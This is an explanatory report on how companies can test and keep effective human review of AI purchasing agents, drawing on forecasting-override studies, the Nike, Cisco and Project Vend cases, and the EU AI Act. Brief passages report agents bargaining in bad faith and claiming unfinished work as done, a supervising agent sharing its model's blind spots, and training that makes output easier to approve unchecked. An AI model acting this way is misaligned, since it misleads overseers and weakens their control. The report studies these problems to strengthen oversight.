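|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
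| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more errors in other ways.) The biggest loss came between the first two steps. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A buyer can make the same mistake by checking the arithmetic on an order for seals and the supplier's delivery record without asking where the rings come from.

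Reviewers with more skill at the underlying task fixed more of the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results give the pump maker a reason to assign reviews to people who know seals and freight rather than to the staff who use the agent most.

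A visible failure may briefly make people more attentive. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a program failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The success rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks. A different choice of errors could have produced a much higher or lower average, so a single number could mislead a company about how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

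### What overrides did in supply chains

In forecasting and restocking, the more common complaint is that people overrule the software too often. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined over 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Planners could change the forecasts a program produced, and on average they changed 75% of them. At the food company they changed 91%. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) analyse the same forecasts in more detail in a scholarly journal.

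At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, a modest gain for so much work. Large changes tended to help, probably because a planner needs a good reason to risk one. Small changes made little difference and sometimes did harm. Downward changes helped far more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction. If these companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor upward changes on optimism about promotions. At the pump maker, the same caution applies when a buyer raises the agent's order for seals "to be safe".

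When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the error more than doubled, from 32% to 65%. But these changes weren't necessarily mistakes, because the planners often used "forecast" to mean the stock needed to cover almost any level of demand, rather than likely sales. Reviewers therefore need to record why they overrode a number and what the new one means, or the company can't tell later whether the override was a mistake.

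*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later and less encouraging analysis, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. It found that planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products. It also found little evidence that planners made good use of information the program lacked. They seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead.

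Forecast accuracy doesn't measure profit, however, and past records can't show what would have happened without the override. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, solved the second problem with an experiment at a US car parts retailer. A program suggested slow-selling products to remove from the shelves, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned stores to have the buyers' decisions either followed or ignored. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

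Overall, the buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The program had no sales history to learn from for new products, while the buyers could talk to the original manufacturers and learn which parts were failing. The manufacturers see this early because dealers carry out the repairs during a car's warranty period and buy the parts from them. The overrides lost money on older products, where the program already had years of sales data.

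In a second experiment at a spare parts chain, described in Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants could change the forecast that went into the stock program, which then made the decision. Profitability was 4.92% higher than under full automation. The two experiments involved different decisions, so they don't prove that correcting an input is better than vetoing an outcome. But correcting an input lets a person add the one fact she knows and leave the rest of the calculation alone. The pump maker's buyer could enter "this firm supplies 90% of the rings" and let the system recalculate the risk score.

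The gain was very uneven. Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The top fifth of products, ranked by the gross margin each had earned the year before, accounted for 97% of the total gain. In three of the four lowest tenths, the merchants' changes reduced profits, although one of those results was weak. For new products, the merchants cut the forecasts' mean squared error by about 60%. For established products, they changed about four in five forecasts without improving average accuracy, though profits on the high-margin ones still rose.

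This pattern may help explain why people working with AI did poorly on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments. Such an average can hide large gains in cases where the person knows something the system doesn't, as a buyer does if she has phoned the seal maker after the fire at the powder plant. For a weekly order of bolts, she probably knows nothing that isn't in the stock records.

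Overload can make people override a tool more often as well as less often. The business school IESE describes a study of the clothing chain Zara in which most managers were more likely to depart from the recommended prices when they had too many to check. Clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned made the managers who overrode the most follow the tool more often. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports a field experiment in which store managers delayed orders that an automatic restocking system recommended and rushed to place others that it didn't. A company that counts only missed errors wouldn't notice losses from overrides like these, so it also has to measure the wrongful block rate.

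### Running the agent beside current practice

Before the pump maker can test its reviewers, it needs to know what mistakes its agent makes. The safest way to find out is to have the agent propose responses to real disruptions for a few months without carrying them out. The buyers handle each disruption as usual and don't see the agent's proposals. Afterwards, two experienced people compare each proposal with the buyer's decision, without knowing which is which, and record any errors and their likely cost.

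In an invented example, the agent proposes 60 carrier changes in that time, and the two judges find that five were wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 8%, but the plausible range is about 4% to 18%. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, reviewing carrier changes would lose money at a 4% error rate and easily pay for itself at 18%. The trial run will therefore rarely be enough to show whether review is worth its cost, but it does produce a list of realistic mistakes to use in the next test.

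When the buyer and the agent disagree, the company follows one of them and never learns how the other choice would have turned out. For cheap, frequent purchases, it can copy the car parts experiment by following the buyer on a random half of the disagreements and the agent on the other half. It can't do that with a $2 million replacement, but the judges can test the agent on past disruptions, giving it only the information available at the time. However, a recent language model's training data may include the outcome of a well-known event.

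### Planting errors in the review queue

A trial run measures how often the agent makes mistakes. To measure how often reviewers catch them, a company can plant errors deliberately. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call "canaries". Anthropic did this by slipping one dangerous command into each tester's session.

The pump maker should plant its errors in a copy of the review queue that looks like the real one but is not connected to the purchasing system or the supplier map. Otherwise, an approved mistake could become an order, or an invented fire could be recorded on the map as fact. Reviewers often need to make phone calls, and a buyer who rings the real seal maker about an invented fire could start a rumour. A colleague can play the supplier instead, following a script and giving the right answer only to reviewers who ask the right question.

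Each planted error should come from the trial run or from a known near miss, and a second expert should confirm that it is an error and that a careful reviewer could find it. The remaining proposals have to be correct so that the company can use them to measure the wrongful block rate. For every proposal, the testers record whether the reviewer stopped it, what reason she gave, and how long she took. They need the reason because a reviewer can stop a faulty order without finding the error, as when a buyer rejects an order with the wrong part number because she dislikes the supplier.

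A higher share of errors makes the test shorter but less realistic. If 8% of the test proposals are wrong, as in the carrier case, the company needs 500 proposals to include 40 errors, which takes 100 hours at 12 minutes each. Raising the share to 20% cuts this to 200 proposals and 40 hours, but reviewers who keep finding errors become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary day. After the first round of the programming study, participants saw how many of their programs had been wrong, and one reported suspecting "a trap" as a result. Spreading the test over several weeks and placing the errors at random makes it less artificial.

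Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on a measure without doing the job better. The company should tell reviewers soon after each test what they missed, and keep individual scores out of pay reviews. A missed error can instead lead to a break, a change of duties or more training.

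### What 26 out of 40 means

Here is an invented result for carrier changes:

| Proposals in the test | Number | Stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight total doesn't match the rates | 10 | 10 | 8 minutes |
| Carrier's insurance has expired | 10 | 8 | 11 minutes |
| Delivery date ignores a port closure | 10 | 6 | 14 minutes |
| New carrier uses the same ship as the old one | 10 | 2 | 12 minutes |
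| Correct proposals | 160 | 8 | 12 minutes |

The reviewers caught 26 of the 40 errors, a catch rate of 65%, and wrongly blocked eight of 160 correct proposals, or 5%. Since 65% is above the 57% needed to break even, it is tempting to conclude that review pays. But 40 errors are a small sample. For k errors caught out of n, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result with 95% confidence:

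(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

With k = 26 and n = 40, this is 0.637 ± 0.142, or about 50% to 78%. The 57% is well inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether the pump maker should review carrier changes.

The break-even rate is uncertain because it depends on the wrongful block rate. Eight wrongful blocks out of 160 are consistent with a true rate of about 2.6% to 9.6%. For review to break even, reviewers would need to catch 50% of errors at the low end of that range and 71% at the high end.

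A larger test would help, but it would be expensive. If the catch rate stayed at 65%, the company would need roughly 150 planted errors before the lower end of the range rose above 57%. With one error in every five proposals, that means 750 proposals and 150 hours. Shortening the queue may be cheaper. The carrier case assumed a four-hour wait that cost $1,600. If reviewers answered within an hour, the delay would cost $400, and they would need to catch only 27% of errors, or 41% with the highest plausible wrongful block rate. Both figures are below the 50% to 78% range, so the company wouldn't need further testing to show that review pays for itself.

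The formula also treats the 40 results as independent. If two people did all the reviews, the result describes those two and may not hold for a colleague who covers for them.

The rows of the table are more useful than the total. Reviewers missed eight of the ten cases in which the new carrier used the same ship as the old one, and they spent as long on those proposals as on the correct ones. Giving them more time or warning them to be careful would probably not help much, but adding the ship's name to the approval page might, and the next test can show whether it did. Ten cases are too few to measure the catch rate precisely (catching two of ten is consistent with a true rate of 6% to 51%), but they are enough to choose what to fix first.

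The total also depends on the mix of errors the testers planted, which was ten of each kind. If half of the agent's real errors are the shared-ship kind and the other three kinds are equally common, the same reviewers would catch only 50% of them. The company should therefore weight each row by how often that error occurred in the trial run and how much it would cost.

### Why the approval rate proves little

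Many companies will have an approval rate long before they have a test result, because the system records it automatically. But reviewers with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many errors they catch. Suppose the agent makes 500 proposals, of which 40 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 26 of the wrong ones and 23 good ones, so she approves 90.2% of the total. Another rejects 49 at random without reading any. He also approves 90.2%, but catches only about four of the wrong ones.

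A high rejection rate isn't good evidence of careful review either. The car parts buyers overruled more than half of the suggestions and lost money. Review time is also a weak guide. In the programming study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time and accuracy in a simple comparison, though slower people did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for other differences. Reviewers can spend a long time checking the wrong thing, but a sudden drop in review time is still worth asking about.

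In the programming study, reviewers were nearly as confident when they missed an error as when they found one, so their confidence did not help identify missed errors. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, averaging 4.14 out of 5 for errors caught and 3.49 for errors missed. These ratings were only meaningful when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call every review thorough.

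A company can do real damage by using the approval rate to improve the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired reviewers approve smooth, confident summaries, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and further training makes the agent's output easier to approve without careful review. A purchasing department can start the same loop without training a model if it raises the agent's spending limit after 200 approvals in a row. It should base the limit on the catch rate and on how the orders turned out.

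### Keeping reviewers able to judge and refuse

Reviewers who catch the agent's mistakes this year may miss them later. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is for the rare moment when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies strongly to agents, and that overseeing them erodes the skills oversight requires. A buyer who has spent two years only approving the agent's choices may no longer know which seal makers share a ring supplier.

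The position paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. That difference is real, but the paper's evidence of lost skill is still early. It includes developers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper doesn't establish how fast the share of mistakes a reviewer catches would fall, or whether a buyer would lose the knowledge that matters.

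The pump maker can repeat its test to check whether reviewers are catching fewer errors, but one repeat won't show much. If the catch rate fell from 65% to 50% between two tests with 40 errors each, the drop could easily be chance. The company would have to combine results from several rounds, or use the same kinds of error each time and track the kinds that reviewers used to catch.

Practice without the agent is the most direct protection. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the task themselves and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Each buyer at the pump maker could trace one disruption a month by hand, then compare her answer with the agent's. This takes a few hours, keeps her in touch with suppliers, and adds to the record of the agent's errors. New buyers need this practice most, because someone who starts out approving an agent's orders may never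 learn to place good orders herself.

Feedback may train reviewers to catch more errors. In the programming study, people fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first programs had done. More of their checks led them to recognise the error, though they didn't check more often. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the task. People were also just as confident as before when they were wrong. Useful feedback would give a buyer the question that would have exposed the error, such as "Which ship will carry the goods?", and not only her score.

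None of this helps if refusing a proposal hurts the reviewer's career. Mitchell and colleagues say that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the action she approves, and that the company should reward careful scrutiny rather than output. At the pump maker, a logistics manager whose bonus depends on punctual shipments has a reason to approve any carrier that promises on-time delivery. When she documents a refusal, the company could exclude any resulting delay from her targets. It could also let her stop a proposal without her manager's consent. Fildes and Goodwin similarly advise companies to examine large forecasting errors to improve the process, not to assign blame.

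The company can test whether that protection works by planting the same kinds of error in two sets of proposals and adding a note to one set saying the plant manager wants the shipment to leave today. If reviewers catch clearly fewer errors in that set, they don't yet believe they are allowed to refuse.

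## Stopping and reversing a wrong action

In the invented test, the pump maker's reviewers missed 14 of the 40 planted errors. In daily use, missed errors become real orders, and their cost depends on how soon somebody notices them and how much the company can still reverse.

Suppose at nine on a Monday morning the agent reads that a fire has closed the current seal maker's plant. The report is false because the journalist confused the firm with another that has a similar name. The agent orders 300 seals from the second seal maker, the most it may order without review. It books fast freight for them and asks the buyer to approve another 600. At ten, the buyer phones the current seal maker about an invoice and learns that the plant is open.

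### From suspension to restart

The buyer should first suspend the agent's authority to send orders, in the purchasing system rather than by instructing the agent. The suspension also has to cover requests that go ahead when nobody answers, such as a change to a vetted carrier at the booking deadline. Otherwise the agent could commit the company again after everyone thought it had stopped. The Foley & Lardner article on Mondaq advises manufacturers to require a manual override in the vendor's contract, and to specify there who bears the loss if the override is unavailable. The pump maker should also test the override before it needs it.

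Next she has to find everything the agent did because of the false report. A search for orders to the second seal maker would miss the freight booking and any order the agent held back from the current seal maker. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, in which the system tags each piece of data with its origin and passes the tag on at every step. If each order carries the tag of the news report behind it, one query can list every order based on the false report. The agent may also have marked the plant as closed on the supplier map. If so, the buyer has to correct that entry, or the agent will order the seals again as soon as it restarts.

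She should then cancel the orders with the earliest cancellation deadlines first, rather than starting with the largest. She should phone suppliers as well as send them cancellation notices, because a seal maker that hasn't read the notice will keep buying rings. She should also call the current seal maker to confirm that its orders stand.

While the agent is suspended, people have to place its orders. At five minutes each, the pump maker's 200 weekly reorders take about 17 hours, which its buyers can manage for a week or two if they know the usual quantities and what is already on the way. If the fault is only in how the agent handles news reports, the company can let it keep reordering bolts, since those orders don't depend on the news.

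To find the cause, the company can give the agent the same report 30 times in a copy of the system. If the agent orders seals every time, it is reacting consistently to bad information, and the remedy is to require a second source or a phone call before any emergency order. If it orders in only a few runs, the agent is inconsistent, and a better news source won't fix that. The investigation should begin with the first step. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment with a planning agent, an executing agent and a checking agent, in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few earlier errors.

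The head of purchasing should decide whether to restart the agent, because she doesn't depend on it to get through the day's work. She needs to know that somebody has found the cause, corrected the records and rerun the case successfully. For the first weeks after the restart, a buyer can approve every emergency order. If nobody finds the cause, the agent should return with less authority.

### What the company can still take back

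The contract determines the exact terms, but an action generally gets harder to undo as more people outside the company have to agree:

| Action | Who has to agree to undo it | When undoing it becomes costly |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order | Nobody outside the company | When the agent sends it |
| Order sent but not accepted | Usually nobody, if the withdrawal arrives in time | When the supplier accepts, which takes seconds if its software does so automatically |
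| Accepted order | The supplier | When the supplier buys materials or starts production |
| Goods in transit | The supplier and the carrier | When the goods leave, after which somebody has to pay for a return or a new destination |
| Terminated supplier | The old supplier | When it sells its capacity to another customer |

An order for a standard part is easier to cancel than an order for a special one, because the supplier can sell the part to somebody else. A motor housing that fits only one pump is worth little to anyone but the pump maker once the supplier has cast it.

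The next table compares three versions of the example, which differ in when the buyer finds out that the report is false. The current seal maker charges $40 a seal and the second one charges $52. Staff time costs $60 an hour. All the figures are invented.

| Error found after | What has happened | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | The agent has ordered 300 seals and booked freight, and the request for 600 is waiting | Cancel both free of charge and reject the request | $120 for two hours of staff time |
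| One day | The buyer has approved the 600, and the supplier has accepted everything and bought rings | Pay a 20% charge on $46,800 of seals and $600 for the freight | $10,440, including eight hours of staff time |
| One week | 300 seals have arrived, and the head of purchasing has cancelled the current seal maker's order for 900 | Keep all 900 new seals and return to the current maker next month | $15,600, including 40 hours of staff time |

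After a week, the buyer's instinct may be to undo everything. But the current seal maker has sold its capacity for the month to another customer, so getting it back costs extra:

| Cost after one week | Undo everything | Keep the 900 seals |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price of the second maker's seals | $3,600 | $10,800 |
| Fast freight, already used | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 50% charge to cancel 600 half-finished seals | $15,600 | $0 |
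| Surcharge for the current maker's capacity | $9,000 | $0 |
| Storage of 300 surplus seals | $1,500 | $0 |
| Staff time | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | **$34,500** | **$15,600** |

The order was a mistake on Monday, but a week later the pump maker needs the seals. Before cancelling an order, a buyer should therefore ask whether she would place it today.

Two people approved actions that week, and either could have found the error by phoning the seal maker. Both read the same false report. The head of purchasing also saw 900 seals on order from another firm, which could seem to confirm that the plant had closed.

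### Nike: the damage outlasted the repair

The best-documented cases of wrong orders on a large scale are older than language-model agents. In June 2000, Nike began using planning software from i2 to decide how many shoes its factories should make. In February 2001, in a notice to investors (*Form 8-K*, 2001), Nike cut its profit forecast for the quarter from at least $0.50 a share to between $0.34 and $0.38, and blamed the new system for part of the shortfall.

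According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*, Nike said that staff had placed some orders in both the old system and the new one, while other orders got lost. Shareholders sued, alleging that the software sent double orders for millions of unpopular shoes and too few orders for popular ones (King, 2002, *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation*). Nike allegedly ended up with as much as $90 million of slow-selling shoes and was $80–100 million short of popular ones. It flew some pairs in at an extra $3.25 to $7.25 each.

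The people closest to the software could have noticed the problem first. According to the complaint, two managers had told i2 before the launch that the programs handled data differently and couldn't cope with the number of products. Nike also had daily and weekly order reports, but it is unknown whether senior executives saw the problem in them. King, a federal judge, dismissed the complaint partly because it didn't establish what the reports contained or who had read them, but he allowed a new one to be filed.

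Finding the wrong orders was hard because the software deleted order data after six to eight weeks, according to court documents described in CIO's *Nike Rebounds*. After that, planners could not look up what they had asked each factory to make. Nike's manufacturing cycle was nine months, so the records disappeared long before the shoes arrived. A company should keep every order, and the reasons for it, at least until it has received and paid for the goods.

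The mistake became costly to correct once the factories had made the wrong shoes. Nike told CIO that it had fixed the problems by November 2000. But in its *Form 10-Q* (2001) for the quarter that ended in February, Nike expected to be selling off the surplus until about November 2001, a year after the repair. Nike blamed weaker demand as well as the software for a 15% fall in US footwear revenue that quarter.

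Nike's finance chief said the shortages hurt profits more than the surplus did, because the company lost sales of shoes it couldn't deliver. So besides looking for orders to cancel, a recovery team has to compare the agent's orders with what the company needs and find any orders the agent should have placed but didn't.

### Cisco: a supplier had the better view

Cisco, which makes network equipment, overbought because its managers believed in demand that was partly imaginary, not because of a software fault of this kind. During the shortages of 2000, customers who were tired of waiting ordered the same equipment from several distributors, according to MHL News' *Invisible duplicate orders impact sales forecasts*. Cisco saw a growing backlog and bought more parts. When customers cancelled the duplicates, the backlog vanished. In April 2001, Cisco (2001) announced that it expected revenue to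 fall by about 30% in a single quarter. The business magazine strategy+business reports that Cisco kept sending orders to suppliers as customers' orders dried up, and that its stocks of raw parts more than quadrupled between two quarters of 2000.

Solectron built equipment for Cisco, Ericsson and Lucent, so it could have noticed the excess by adding up their forecasts. DQ India's *Why the Supply Chain Broke Down*, reprinted from BusinessWeek, reports Solectron officials' claim that by autumn 2000 the total was too high under even the most optimistic assumptions. The customers told Solectron to keep producing and promised to pay for any excess. By the time they cut their orders, Solectron couldn't stop deliveries from all of its 4,000 suppliers, and it was left with $4.7 billion in inventory. The officials said this afterwards and had an interest in blaming the customers, but a shared supplier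 does see a total that no single customer can. The CFO's *Cisco faces uncertain future* (2001) quotes Cisco's chief executive admitting that the company had underestimated how fast and how far demand would fall.

Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of excess inventory and purchase commitments. In its annual report, Cisco (2001) shows what became of the first $572 million by the end of July, about three months later:

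| What Cisco did | Amount written off | Amount recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled purchase commitments with suppliers | $329 million | $129 million | 39% |
| Sold parts | $89 million | $9 million | 10% |
| Used parts after all | $49 million | $49 million | 100% |
| Scrapped parts | $105 million | $0 | 0% |

Cisco got back a larger share of its loss on commitments than on parts it sold or scrapped. That is a good reason to call suppliers before they deliver, even if it is far too late to cancel for free. However, these figures cover only a quarter of the write-off, and Cisco may have settled the easiest cases first. The best result came from parts Cisco found a use for, so the pump maker should also look for ways to use its parts before it pays to cancel anything.

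### Project Vend: an error stopped before it became a contract

In a more recent case involving much smaller sums, Anthropic let a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. After the first phase in 2025, Anthropic concluded that Claudius was good at finding suppliers but made too many mistakes to run the shop. In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools largely ended the weeks of losses, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

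Claudius still made errors of judgement. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the chief executive agent cancelled the plan.

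Correcting the mistake cost almost nothing because nobody had signed a contract, but it depended on a colleague who read the exchange and knew an obscure law. The second agent was not a safeguard. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of its blind spots. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A purchasing department that uses one agent to supervise another can expect similar gaps.

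Anthropic gave Claudius, its shopkeeping agent, no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would always check a purchase first. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad purchases this check prevented. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them was among the most effective changes. Employees were trying to trick the agent, so it probably made mistakes more often than it would in an ordinary shop.

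Published warnings for manufacturers rely partly on imagined cases. The Foley & Lardner article describes four. In one, an agent reads duplicated demand data and over-orders, much as Nike's software did. In another, it mistakes late data for a late shipment and pays for air freight, but the original goods arrive on time. The article names no company where any of the four has happened, and imagined cases can't show how common such failures are or what a typical one costs. Real failures may go unreported, since a firm that pays a supplier $10,000 to cancel an order has no reason to announce it. Nike and Cisco had to explain their losses because they were listed companies and the amounts changed their earnings.

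### When the supplier also uses an agent

Suppose the second seal maker has an agent too. At nine, it receives the order for 300 seals, accepts it within seconds, and orders 300 rings from the ring maker, whose own agent orders powder. At ten, the pump maker's buyer suspends her agent. This doesn't stop the other two agents, and the seal maker still has an accepted order and rings on the way.

Reid and colleagues describe this as a loss of unilateral reach. The same people can inspect and stop every agent inside one company, but when agents from different companies interact, each firm controls only its own. The pump maker's records contain the messages its agent sent and received, but not how the seal maker's agent interpreted them or what it did next. The seal maker can see the ring order but not the false news report that led to it. Reconstructing the whole exchange requires both sets of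 records, and the two firms may not want to share them after an expensive mistake.

The two companies may also disagree about what their agents agreed. If the pump maker's agent asks to "reserve" 600 seals, it may mean an option that lapses, while the seal maker's agent may treat the message as a firm order. A standard message format would reveal a missing quantity or date, but not that the companies use the same word differently, so Reid and colleagues recommend that companies define terms such as "place order" and "delivery" in their agreement. They also suggest joint tests in a shared environment, where the two companies could find such misunderstandings before any money is at stake.

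The same agreement should set a cancellation period for high-value orders, name an arbitrator and specify what counts as evidence. Without those terms, each company can claim that its agent acted correctly, and neither will pay. Reid and colleagues caution that arbitration works only at human speed, while the agents may place a dozen more orders within hours, so they also recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-value commitments beforehand.

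The pump maker can estimate how much a longer cancellation period is worth. In the example, 24 hours of free cancellation would have cut the cost of correction after one day from $10,440 to $480, a saving of $9,960. If one emergency order in 20 is based on a false report, the longer period is worth up to $498 per order. The seal maker may want more than that, because it would have to wait a day before buying rings or risk paying for them itself. In a real shortage, the pump maker could also lose its place in the queue because of that wait.

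The buyer shouldn't rely on the other agent's word that it is too late to cancel something. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith, and they warn that an agent may claim to have finished work it hasn't done. If a seal maker's agent says it has already bought the rings, for example, it should be able to produce the ring maker's invoice.

Their framework proposes these terms but doesn't test how well they work. The problem is also still uncommon. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted by mid-2026 mostly gave their outward-facing agents narrow tasks, such as extracting information from documents. But a buyer can't always tell whether a person or an agent has answered her message, so a firm may already be dealing with another company's agent without knowing it. The pump maker can ask each important supplier whether an agent accepts its orders and,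 if one does, get the name and phone number of the person who can stop it.

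## What the law requires companies to disclose, review and record

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A buyer in the EU who gets a message from a supplier's agent should therefore know that it came from an agent. The duty protects people, so it doesn't help when two companies' agents deal only with each other. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated in 2026).

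Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer if it uses a system in its work. The pump maker is a deployer if it buys its agent, and both a provider and a deployer if it builds one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act also covers vendors based outside the EU when they sell there.

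Providers and deployers of any AI system must also support the "AI literacy" of staff who work with it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law signed that July, softened this duty. Companies must now take measures that develop their staff's knowledge, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still tells employers to ensure an appropriate understanding, which is closer to the old rule. The pump maker could meet the duty by training its buyers on the kinds of error they missed in its tests.

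### What the Act demands of high-risk systems

Much stricter duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Four articles matter most for human review.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs have to help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention the version of the language model or the text of its instructions, although an investigator would need both to reproduce the decision behind a bad order.

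Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks, the oversight it needs and how to read its logs. A buyer of any agent can ask for the same information. A vendor that advertises 98% accuracy should be able to say which task it measured and how many of the test events were relevant.

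Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The safeguards should match the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

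Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could comply with a human on the loop if that person can intervene in time. Two people generally have to confirm a result before the deployer acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. A vendor's approval button is therefore not proof of compliance. The article also sets no minimum catch rate, so an on-screen warning about automation bias might seem to satisfy part of it even if reviewers still missed most errors, though the word "effectively" gives a regulator some room to demand more.

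Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias. But it has little control over how many proposals a buyer reviews in a day or whether refusing one costs her a bonus, because the deployer decides both.

Article 26 covers some of that ground. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists these duties for deployers:

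- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines
- report serious incidents immediately
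- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

"Support" could reasonably include enough time to read a proposal. If the pump maker's agent were high-risk, its supplier map would count as input data, and a map nobody had checked for four years might breach the third duty.

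The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach of the duties above. Legal 500 warns of fines of up to €35 million or 7%, but that maximum is for practices the Act bans outright.

### Whether a supply chain agent is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. The first case applies when a product regulated under the laws in Annex I needs an outside safety assessment, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure.

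Purchasing isn't on that list, so an agent that reads about a fire, traces it to a seal maker and proposes another supplier has no listed purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a system falls outside Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The agents that AlMahri and colleagues built, and the pump maker's own, therefore appear not to be high-risk. A company could still bring its agent within the list by giving it a listed use.

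An AI agent can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is used in critical infrastructure. Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate work unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

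The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines:

| Treated as high-risk | Not treated as high-risk |
|---|---|
| A pressure sensor in a water supply | Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently |
| A system that adjusts traffic lights | Traffic analysis that doesn't directly change the signals |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns | Detection of anomalies that a grid operator then checks |

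The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, since an operator may also check a warning that supports a shutdown. The Commission even leaves out a forecast of grid imbalances that it says could affect the stability of the supply, because the link to harm isn't direct.

An ordering agent most resembles the pipeline forecast. If a waterworks lets an agent order its chlorine, but a gauge on the tank triggers a separate alarm and the staff keep a reserve, a missed order is unlikely to endanger anyone. If the agent replaced both the gauge and the person who checked the tank, its failure could put untreated water in people's taps, and the waterworks would have a much weaker case for calling it an efficiency tool. The pump maker's position is easier because an agent that buys seals in a factory doesn't manage or operate the water supply, even if some of the company's pumps end up in waterworks.

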